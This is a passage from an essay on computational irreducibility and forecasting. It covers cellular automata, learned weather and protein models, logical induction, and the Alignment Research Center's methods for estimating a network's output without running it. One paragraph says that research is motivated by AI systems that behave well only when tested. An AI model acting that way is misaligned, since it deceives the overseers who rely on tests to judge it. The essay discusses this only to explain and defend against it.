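Sornette (2025) makes a bolder version of the same claim in *Mastering Uncertainty*. He calls Wolfram's message misleading and says that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. His example is the air in a room. The molecules move chaotically, but the pressure, volume and temperature of the air follow the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant.

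Sornette has spent much of his career studying financial crises, and he wants forecasters to work more like doctors, who can recognise that a patient is at risk without knowing which day the illness will start. He thinks forecasters can look for signs that a market or an ecosystem is becoming unstable, such as slower recovery from shocks. He says his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of large falls in Chinese shares. He doesn't say how often such warnings were false alarms, so it is hard to judge how good the method is.

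Gases are predictable on a large scale because no single molecule matters. *Prediction* puts the number of molecules in an office at about 10²⁵ and notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the individual deviations almost entirely cancel out. If every molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the room, the number in one half will typically differ from an even split by only about one part in three trillion.

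Engineers design computers so that individual steps matter. Circuits do use averaging at the lowest level, treating one range of voltages as a 1 and another as a 0, so the movements of single electrons make no difference. But the resulting bits are already the coarse description, and changing any one of them may change everything that follows. In the small version of Rivest's puzzle, ten squarings of 2 with n = 77 gave the answer 16. If the solver mistakenly writes 24 instead of 25 at the third squaring, the final answer is 58. Knowing the average of the remainders along the way would not help anyone find the correct answer.

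Asking only about large-scale features doesn't avoid the problem either, because a machine can make a large-scale event depend on a single bit. Suppose a computer opens the gates of a dam if the trillionth centre cell of Rule 30 is black. The water level downstream is a large-scale quantity, like the pressure of a gas, but forecasting it accurately requires knowing the colour of that cell. Describing the river with different variables won't remove this dependence, so forecasting the level without running Rule 30 that far would require a shortcut for Rule 30 itself.

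I would not apply this to every program.

Some programs are designed to guarantee an important feature of their output. A correct sorting program, for example, puts any list in order. Other programs add up so many small contributions that a single wrong step barely changes the total. An AI model's loss is an average over a large amount of text, so a training run may be predictable in some respects, like a gas, and hard to predict in others, like the output of a cipher.

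### Ideas that nobody has had yet

The pessimistic claim concerns human history, where new knowledge keeps changing what people can do. Popper set it out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks the search for laws governing the overall course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. If someone could state today a theory that scientists will discover in 2040, people would already have it.

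Popper's argument rules out predictions only to the extent that the outcome depends on new knowledge. He accepted that economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

It also relies on his earlier claim that a predictor can't predict its own future results. A teacher can often predict what a student will work out next because the teacher already knows it, but humanity as a whole has no such teacher. A predictor that worked out a discovery before everyone else would itself have made the discovery.

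In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch draws a related distinction between "prediction", a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy", a claim to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict the date of the next eclipse, but a description of the economy in 2200 would be prophecy because the economy will depend on ideas that people have not yet had. Deutsch thinks prophecy is biased towards pessimism, since people can foresee problems more easily than the ideas that will solve them. One of his examples is Thomas Malthus, who in 1798 expected population growth to keep outrunning the food supply and could not take account of farming methods that nobody had yet invented.

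These arguments are convincing about the content of a new idea, but much weaker about when it will arrive. Suppose mathematicians have long settled about 2% of a large set of open problems each year. If that rate continues, a typical problem in the set has about an 18% chance of being settled within ten years. A forecaster can calculate this without knowing how to solve any of the problems. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. He lowered his predicted rate in 1975, and the trend then continued for decades, although he couldn't have described most of the inventions that kept it going.

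The weak point of such forecasts is the assumed rate. Chip companies used Moore's forecast as a target, which probably helped it come true, but most ideas have no industry working to produce them on schedule. The rate can also change if someone finds a better way of producing ideas, and Popper's argument applies to that discovery too. Deutsch would object that a past rate is no basis for prediction without an explanation of why it should continue. That objection seems too strict, because a rough probability can still be better than none, but it is a good reason to distrust a precise one.

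People can often predict the effects of an idea if they define it by what it would do. Nobody knows whether there is a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, but cryptographers know which keys it would break and can prepare replacements in case someone finds one. This approach fails for ideas nobody has thought to ask about. Someone in 1800 could have worked out some effects of cheaper candles, but would hardly have asked about the effects of radio.

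Mathematical proofs allow a few firm predictions about ideas that don't exist yet. AI systems proved in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, so no future mathematician or machine will find a way to compute the permanent exactly with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. This counts as a prediction in Deutsch's sense. No such proof rules out a shortcut for computing the centre column of Rule 30. Forty years of failed attempts make it less likely that someone will find one soon, but nobody knows how many promising ideas remain untried.

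## Whether learned models can replace step-by-step simulation

If a process has a shortcut that nobody has thought of, a neural network trained on examples of the process might find it. A network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the previous layer's results, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the examples. Wolfram expects networks to find pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and to fail elsewhere. People who think forecasts are limited mainly by ideas we haven't found yet can hope that networks will predict much more than Wolfram expects.

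### Cellular automata and the Game of Life

In 2024 Wolfram trained a network to continue the patterns of a cellular automaton that mixes simple and complicated regions. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and he trained it on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Given the first part of a pattern, it predicted the simple regions mostly correctly, but in the complicated regions it got only the general look right. By the end, more training seemed unlikely to help much, although the network had sometimes improved suddenly and he couldn't rule out further sudden improvements.

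Wolfram also trained a simpler network to predict the paths of three bodies under gravity directly from their starting positions and velocities. The network handled simple paths but did worse as they became more complicated. He counts this as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible.

A network's failure is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because networks also fail at tasks with known solutions. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) designed by hand a network with 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 parameters that predicts n steps of the game perfectly. They then trained 64 networks of this size for each n, starting from random values. About 5% learned to predict one step, and none learned two or more. For three or more steps, even networks 24 times as wide didn't learn reliably. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine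 Learning* (2024) also reports no success with the smallest networks at three or more steps.

Much of the difficulty in learning a single step came from the choice of activation function, the curve a network applies to each intermediate result. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) replaced the standard bent line with an adjustable quadratic, and networks with 29 or 34 trainable parameters then learned the rule in all 128 runs. The task was the same as in 2020, so the earlier failures came from the networks and their training. The new networks have two layers for every step of the game, so even a perfect one computes every step rather than skipping ahead.

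Networks can struggle with rules that are easy to predict by other means. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports that a parity rule, under which a cell's colour depends on whether an odd number of certain cells are black, can be hard for a network to learn even though the rule is short and exact. Rule 102 is a parity rule, and a few lines of algebra can predict its state 1,024 steps ahead.

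### What happens when a network has to skip steps

Several recent experiments measure how a network's accuracy falls as it has to skip more steps. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a network is given ten rows of 20 cells, all produced by a rule that was not in its training data, and has to predict a row that follows. Each cell depends on five cells in the row before, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. A four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, got the entire next row right 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 40% when it had to skip one row and predict the second, and to less than 25% for the third and fourth rows.

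Widening the layers barely improved predictions. Adding layers improved predictions of the third row, up to about 12 layers, but even 16 were not enough to predict the fourth. Networks that wrote out each intermediate row were right more than 90% of the time for up to four steps. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) had already found a drop in accuracy at two and three steps, even when the network was also trained to state the rule.

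Repetition inside the network can also help. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, 2026) gave networks a Game of Life board and a number k, and asked for the board after k steps. A network that ran through its layers once got 8% of the boards completely right. Their best network, which applied the same block of layers repeatedly, got 66%. But two older designs that also repeat their layers got only 5% and 7%, so repetition helps only if training can make use of it.

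These results fit Wolfram's view that a predictor usually has to follow a process step by step. But they come mostly from small networks trained on random rules or boards, most of which may have no useful shortcut. A better test compares rules of different kinds under equal conditions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this with transformers of up to nine layers, which are given a row of 64 cells and must predict the row 48 steps later.

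The networks quickly learned Rule 15. This rule has a perfect shortcut, because each new cell is the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and each cell equals the starting cell 48 places to its left. On Rule 30 the networks made no progress. On Rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more computing power.

Rule 54 produces gliders, small shapes that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. Finzi and colleagues think a network with too little computing power to run the rule has to learn how gliders move and collide, which gives an approximate forecast without computing every step. They tested this by comparing networks that predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly with networks that also wrote out every fourth row on the way. The score counted both the remaining errors and the complexity of what the network had learned. With little computing power,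 the direct networks scored better. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them, probably because they had learned the simple rule and could run it. Networks can therefore learn shortcuts for a rule with complicated behaviour, but here the shortcuts were approximate and scored worse than simulation once the networks had enough computing power to simulate.

The same team's networks did learn to predict Rule 30 eight steps ahead. After eight steps, a cell depends on 17 starting cells, which have only 131,072 possible patterns. After 48 steps, it can depend on all 64 starting cells, which have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns. Success at eight steps therefore gives little reason to expect success at 48.

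The clearest case of networks learning exact shortcuts involves finite automata, which are much simpler machines. A finite automaton has a fixed, usually small, number of states and moves between them as it reads a string of symbols. Each symbol corresponds to a table that gives the next state for every current state. Two such tables can be combined into one that covers both symbols, so a network that combines tables in pairs can process 1,024 symbols in ten rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can always do this, and found that ordinary training leads them to solutions with far fewer layers than steps. However, the learned solutions often failed on strings longer than those in training. The method saves time by working in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the total work. It is also infeasible for a row of 64 cells, because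 each table would need 2⁶⁴ entries.

### Finding a rule without skipping its steps

Networks and other programs are much better at working out a rule from its output. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) gave networks eight successive states of an 8 × 8 grid that followed an unfamiliar rule and asked them to predict the next eight. A standard network got 96.3% of the cells right but completed only 18.9% of the runs without an error. Each run contains 512 predicted cells, so even a network that predicted 99.9% of them correctly would make at least one error in about two runs in five if its errors were independent.

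Small changes in design almost eliminated the errors. One network, with only 2,600 parameters, stored each situation together with what had followed it and completed every run. It had learned to discover a rule and apply it without mistakes, but it saved no steps because it still produced the states one at a time, feeding each prediction back in to get the next.

*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) describes a system that searches for short programs behind sequences of numbers and cellular automata. It found one for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, including Rule 30. A program counted only if it was shorter than the data it explained and correctly predicted terms that the search hadn't seen. For example, a 74.5-bit program generates the first 500 cells of Rule 30's centre column. Someone who didn't know the rule could use this program to continue the column indefinitely, but running it directly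 to the billionth cell would still take about 10¹⁸ updates, as it would for someone who already knew the rule.

### Three bodies and the choice of question

The three-body problem shows that a network's success depends heavily on what it has to predict. *Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 160,000 systems of three stars near the boundary between staying together and breaking up, each for up to 10,000 orbits of the outermost star. It then tested how well learned models could predict whether a system would survive and, separately, its detailed motion.

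Given the first 2,560 orbits of a stable system and an unstable one, the model would correctly pick the stable one 98.5% of the time. With only the first 480 orbits, less than a twentieth of the full simulation, the figure was 96.5%. With only the starting conditions, it was about 91% for the best model. Early motion therefore contains strong signs of a later break-up, and a forecaster who only wants to know whether the system survives can stop the simulation early.

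Detailed motion was much harder to predict, and errors built up over time in every model tested. In *Advancing Solutions for the Three-Body Problem Through Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), the predicted paths stayed close to the true ones for about five of the simulation's time units and then became useless. Wolfram says chaos isn't the main reason for such failures, but these experiments can't separate its effects from those of irreducibility. The networks receive the exact starting state, so measurement error isn't the cause. But they learn an approximate formula, and chaos magnifies any error in it. Rule 30 is a cleaner test of irreducibility because its cells are exactly black or white.

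### Weather forecasts at a fraction of the cost

A physics-based weather forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and repeatedly calculates its state a few minutes ahead. The main high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used grid points about 9 km apart and steps of seven and a half minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. GraphCast, the network that Vonich and Hakim used to test the limit of predictability, covers ten days in 40 six-hour steps. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. It was more accurate than ECMWF's model on 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different quantities, heights and times ahead.

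Some of the saving comes from producing less detail. GraphCast's points are about 28 km apart at the equator and closer together towards the poles. It has about a sixth as many points at each height as ECMWF's model, and 37 heights instead of 137. The rest of the saving comes from taking one large step in place of 48 small ones. GraphCast updates about 1,100 times fewer values per quantity, though an update takes a different amount of computation in each model. It still moves through the ten days in order.

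Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips, as much chip time as making at least 1.3 million forecasts with it. ECMWF has run its own learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since February 2025, and says an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one. If the same ratio held for GraphCast's computation, training it would have taken as much computation as roughly 1,300 physics-based forecasts. A centre that ran 50 forecasts four times a day would run that many in a week.

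The training data required simulation too. GraphCast learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting a physics-based model to observations. Thirty-nine years is the length of about 1,400 ten-day forecasts, and the fitting involves running the model over each stretch several times. ECMWF made ERA5 for many users, so it would be unfair to attribute all of that computation to GraphCast. But GraphCast could not have been trained without it, and each new GraphCast forecast also needs an estimate of the present weather, which forecasting centres usually produce with a physics-based model.

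Even with this overhead included, learned forecasting saves a lot of work for anyone who makes many forecasts. The exact equations for moving air could still be irreducible, because neither kind of forecast solves them exactly. Physics-based models are also approximations, so a network can outperform them without getting the fine detail right.

GraphCast also scores better because its forecasts are blurred. It was trained to minimise the average squared error, which rewards blending possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected error is a weak storm spread over both paths, which is certain to be wrong. Google DeepMind's later system GenCast avoids this by generating many separate forecasts. In 2024 its developers reported that it beat ECMWF's own set of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures, so learned forecasting can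 succeed without blurring.

Unfamiliar weather is harder to forecast with a learned model. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a weather network on data without any tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. In their 2025 results, the network couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms from what it had learned about weaker ones. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the network showed some skill there, apparently because it could transfer what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

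### Protein shapes without the folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. To simulate the folding, a computer repeatedly calculates the forces between atoms and updates the atoms' positions. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating one millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research, who had built a supercomputer for this purpose, published simulations in which 12 small proteins folded. None had more than 80 amino acids, whereas many proteins have several hundred.

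Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without any of these steps. It first searches databases for related chains from other organisms. If two distant positions tend to change together across these chains, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often does less harm if the other changes to match. The network combines many such clues with what it has learned from known structures and improves its proposed shape over several passes, which do not correspond to moments in the folding of a real protein.

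In a 2020 blind test of protein structure prediction, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a typical error of about one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ m) in the position of the main chain, less than the width of an atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind had trained the network on about 170,000 known structures, which took about 11 days with 128 processor cores. Laboratories had needed decades of experiments to determine those structures, so predicting a structure without simulating how the protein folds still depends on a large amount of earlier work, although hardly any of that work was simulation.

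A learned model can often predict a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds, because the shape doesn't depend on the protein's path to it. In experiments that began in the 1950s, Christian Anfinsen and colleagues unfolded a protein with chemicals and found that it regained its shape once they removed the chemicals. For many proteins, the amino acid sequence is enough to determine the final shape. Similarly, a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so nobody has to calculate its path to know where it will stop.

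AlphaFold 2 does worse when these conditions aren't met. Its accuracy fell sharply when the databases contained fewer than about 30 related chains. Some proteins can switch between two different shapes, and Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter reported in 2022 that 94% of AlphaFold 2's predictions for such proteins matched one known shape and missed the other. AlphaFold 2 also reveals little about how a protein reaches its final shape. Carlos Outeiral and colleagues compared the intermediate shapes suggested by several prediction programs, including AlphaFold 2, with folding experiments, and many of the shapes didn't match the experimental results.

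Wolfram accepts that protein prediction has been impressively successful and suspects that networks have found pockets of reducibility nobody knew about. But he thinks some of the success comes from people judging the results by overall shape rather than the exact position of every atom. An error of one ångström is small by almost any standard, so this explains only part of the success. His more serious doubt is that networks may do badly on chains of random amino acids, which have no evolutionary relatives to learn from.

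### Why some processes give way and others don't

Networks do well when the same patterns keep recurring, as storms, gliders and pieces of protein do. Finzi and colleagues' experiment kept the size of the row, the number of steps and the type of network the same, so the difference in results between Rule 54 and Rule 30 must come from the rules, and gliders are the most plausible explanation. It also helps when small errors are tolerable. A weather forecast that is half a degree off is still useful, but a cell is either right or wrong, and one wrong cell can spoil everything after it.

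Proteins are easier to predict because their end state doesn't depend on the path, but learned models don't always need this feature. Networks can also predict the weather, which never settles into an end state, and Rule 15, where predictions must be exactly right. The weather has recurring patterns and its forecasts can tolerate some error, while Rule 15 has an exact formula simple enough to learn. Rule 30 seems to have none of these features, at least for predicting the colour of a distant cell. However, most of the evidence comes from comparing very different processes, and hardly anyone has varied one of these features while holding the others fixed.

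Stronger evidence for irreducibility would need a control. Researchers could train the same networks on Rule 30 and on rules with known shortcuts, such as Rule 102, for 64, 128, 256 and more steps, and count all the computing used, including for training and generating data. If the networks found the shortcut for Rule 102, but the computing they needed for Rule 30 grew as fast as direct simulation whatever their design, it would be hard to blame the failure on poor training. If they also failed on Rule 102, their failure on Rule 30 would be only weak evidence of irreducibility.

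A neural network could seriously damage Wolfram's case by reliably predicting the colour of the nth cell in Rule 30's centre column, far beyond its training range, with total work that grew more slowly than n. His leading example of an irreducible process would then have a shortcut. Better predictions of weather or protein shapes can't have the same effect, because he already allows for pockets of reducibility in both. A network that predicted the folding route of proteins unlike any in its training data, with much less work than simulation, would be harder to reconcile with his view.

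## Whether an outcome can be estimated without computing it

A forecaster who has no shortcut and lacks the computing power to run a process can still give a probability for its result. For a cell far down the centre column of Rule 30, one half seems a sensible probability of black, while nine tenths does not. Because nothing about the cell is random, it is hard to say what makes one half the better estimate.

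### Uncertainty about facts that logic has settled

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. Its input may depend on an unseen coin toss, whose result the forecaster can't work out by thinking harder. Or the computer may be calculating whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, which the forecaster could work out but hasn't. They call the second kind logical uncertainty.

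A laptop can easily find the 87,653rd digit of π, but no known method could compute the 10¹⁰⁰th in practice. Most people would give a 10% probability that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so every true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument requires a probability of zero. Either way 10% is incoherent, and a reasoner can be coherent only if it already knows every consequence of what it knows.

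The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. One response is to apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. That permits a probability of 10% for the digit, but it also permits 90%, so it doesn't explain why 10% is better.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues base their standard on betting. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Every day a slow program proves a few more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. A trader is any betting strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

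Suppose the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for every large n. A trader could sell one share, wait for the proof that settles it, and then sell the next. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader pays out $1 on one sale in ten and makes an average of 10 cents per sale. These profits would grow forever, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at 20 cents. The price has to approach 10 cents unless some trader can spot a pattern in the digits, in which case prices have to follow the pattern.

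Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a program can produce such prices. Their algorithm works through a list of all possible traders, gives each a budget that limits its losses, and pools their orders. It then looks for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. For example, a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must trade nothing at some price in between.

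Some of the guarantees concern very long computations. Suppose an efficient program generates an endless list of programs that all eventually stop. The price on day n of "the nth program stops" then approaches $1, even if running that program would take far longer than the market has existed. If the list instead contains only programs that never stop, the price on day n of "the nth program stops within 2ⁿ steps" approaches $0, and the same holds for any other time limit that a program can calculate. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because there is no way to tell from which day the prices can be trusted.

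One could ask on day n what colour Rule 30's centre cell is at step 2ⁿ. Running the rule that far takes about 4ⁿ updates, which is too many for any trader once n is large. If a shortcut takes only polynomial time in n, some trader uses it, and the prices approach the cells' actual colours. If there is no such shortcut, and no trader can predict the colours better than chance in some other way, the prices settle near 50 cents, provided these cells are black about half the time. A logical inductor would therefore end up using any shortcut this fast, even if no person had discovered it.

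A logical inductor might take an absurdly long time to reach good estimates. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. They also proved that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the logical induction criterion holds, so a logical inductor's first trillion days of prices could be nonsense. The criterion explains why 10% is generally the right price for a claim that a distant digit of pi has a particular value, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast is good.

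### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, started from a rule that mathematicians already use informally (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*). Roughly, if you have probabilities for A and for B and know of no connection between them, you estimate the probability of both by multiplying the two. You should revise the estimate if you later find a connection.

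The number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, can be estimated without finding them. A number near x has a probability of about 1/ln x of being prime, or roughly 11% near 10,000. If we treat the primality of x and x + 2 as independent, the probability that both are prime is about 1/(ln x)², or 1.2% near 10,000. Adding up these probabilities for every number below a million gives about 6,250 pairs, compared with a true count of 8,169.

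The estimate is too low because x being prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. Every prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. If x isn't a multiple of 3, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half of the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies the chance by 3/4. Including the corrections for 5, 7 and the larger primes gives an overall factor of about 1.32. The corrected estimate is about 8,250, within 1% of the true count, and the same formula works for ranges far too large for any computer to check.

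Applying one correction without the others doesn't always improve an estimate. With only the doubling, the estimate would be about 12,500, which is further from the truth than the original. Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can make an estimate worse.

The rule can also fail completely. For pairs of primes that differ by 1, it again predicts about 6,250 below a million, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Someone who hadn't noticed this would trust both estimates equally. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty due to chance from the risk of having missed a connection, and their calculated probabilities cover only chance. Chance alone can matter in a small range. For example, the corrected formula predicts 1.6 twin-prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four.

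Another of their examples is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, produces all zeros. If each output behaves like 256 independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs does so is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Checking by brute force could take around 10⁷⁷ runs of the function. So although the answer is a definite yes or no, 63% may be the best estimate anyone ever has.

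Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn this practice into a program called a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They listed six properties it should have, including that its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

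### Estimating a network's average output

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center settled on the narrower goal of estimating a neural network's average output more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how this could work. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the overall probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by sampling takes about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

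The Center conjectures that, for any type of network or program, some method that reasons from the internal structure can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with about the same amount of computing. It calls this the "matching sampling principle". The method may also need a short explanation of the structure as input. For a single run on a fixed input there is nothing to average, and the method is then allowed as much time as the run itself takes. The principle could therefore be true even if most complex processes are irreducible.

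The method also must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, its structure suggests an average output of 0, and 100 test runs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The Center wants an estimate of 100/2¹⁰⁰, barely above 0, until someone supplies a reason why the other inputs should also give 1. This seems perverse for an ordinary program, but the Center is worried about AI systems that behave well whenever someone tests them.

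*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of untrained networks with random weights without running them on sampled inputs. The inputs are drawn from a bell curve. Each neuron in the first layer adds up weighted inputs, so its total also follows a bell curve, and any negative total is then set to zero. If a neuron's total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, its average after this step is 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. The formula gives this value directly, whereas an average over 10,000 runs would typically be off by about 0.01.

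In later layers, the neurons' totals only roughly follow bell curves and are correlated with one another. The method passes means, variances and correlations from layer to layer, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the higher terms are small enough to drop.

On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most terms did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs, it had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. A sampler with that budget would have a 1% chance of seeing such an event even once. These comparisons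 count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method is often slower than sampling in running time, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

Depth is the main difficulty so far. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center says that its methods break down as networks get deeper and invites others to improve on them. The contest's first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and formulas alone lost to careful sampling, according to *predicting a network without running* by jamesrahenry, one of the entrants. The same entrant's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) reports that the best new method without sampling still had about eight times the error of sampling with evenly spread inputs. Another team tested how much better formulas could do by giving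 one the exact means and correlations at every layer. Even this version, which could not be built in practice, would have come only about fifth.

Whether formulas beat sampling depends on the network's width and depth. In tests by jamesrahenry, formulas beat sampling up to about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, and their advantage lasted beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 wide. The second phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Based on jamesrahenry's tests, formulas should have had the advantage at that size.

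Trained networks are much harder to estimate. Training makes neurons depend on one another, so assuming independence is likely to fail exactly where the network has learned something. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it in an estimate. Most cryptographers also believe that a program's code can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient study of it reveals more than running it would. The Center hopes to avoid this obstacle by watching a network during training and recording structure as it forms. Rivest had a similar advantage with his puzzle because he had chosen the factors himself.

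Even if this works, it will estimate a network's behaviour only during or after training. Anyone who wants to know what a training run will produce before paying for it needs another method, such as scaling laws.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Wu and colleagues suggest that it might one day be possible to estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play. People already do this crudely when they expect the stronger player to win.

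The idea owes much to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, applies the point to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making them. Its programmers couldn't predict them all, but they had good reason to expect it to win.

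In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, explains how he can predict the result of a chess game without predicting its moves. As a weak player, he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is stronger therefore changes his forecast of the result, but not of any one move. He expects the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won, although he can't say which.

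Arbital separates the two forecasts with a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using an observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's move. Suppose a game has 40 critical positions, each with two plausible moves, only one of which avoids defeat. An observer who can't tell them apart gives each a probability of one half. RandomBlue then survives all 40 positions with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, while Deep Blue may well survive them all. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but multiplying them gives a sensible forecast only for RandomBlue. Deep Blue's choices are correlated because the same search for winning moves produces them all.

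An unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake, but when Deep Blue makes one, the observer has probably missed the reason it is good.

Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points, counting a draw as half a win. This forecast uses only past results, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can make it.

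How unpredictable the moves are depends on who is predicting. The model in *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) assigns each legal move a probability based on the player's skill and the ratings that strong chess programs give the options. It can be informative about human players because the programs have done the difficult analysis. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* likewise limits its claim to people predicting without a machine's help, since anyone with a copy of Deep Blue could run it.

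Forecasts of this kind require the forecaster to know the player's goal. In losing chess, a variant where players try to get rid of all their pieces, an observer who assumed the normal rules would predict the wrong winner, and would be more confident the stronger the player was. The player must also be competent in the situation that arises. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. A forecast based on the Go program's record against strong professionals would have given him almost no chance.

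Extra skill doesn't always change the result. Noughts and crosses is a draw if both sides play correctly, so a brilliant player can't beat a careful child. Knowing that two equally strong players both want to win doesn't help much in predicting which of them will. A forecast based on a player's goal also covers only what the player cares about. We might be almost certain that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict how many pawns will be left at the end.

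Outside games, people often know less about an agent's goals and competence. A developer can train an AI system towards a goal without being sure what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations. Arbital argues that one can sometimes be more confident about an agent's methods than its aims. Someone who found a well-built alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that it was designed to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. But such a forecast is vague and still depends on the designers being competent.

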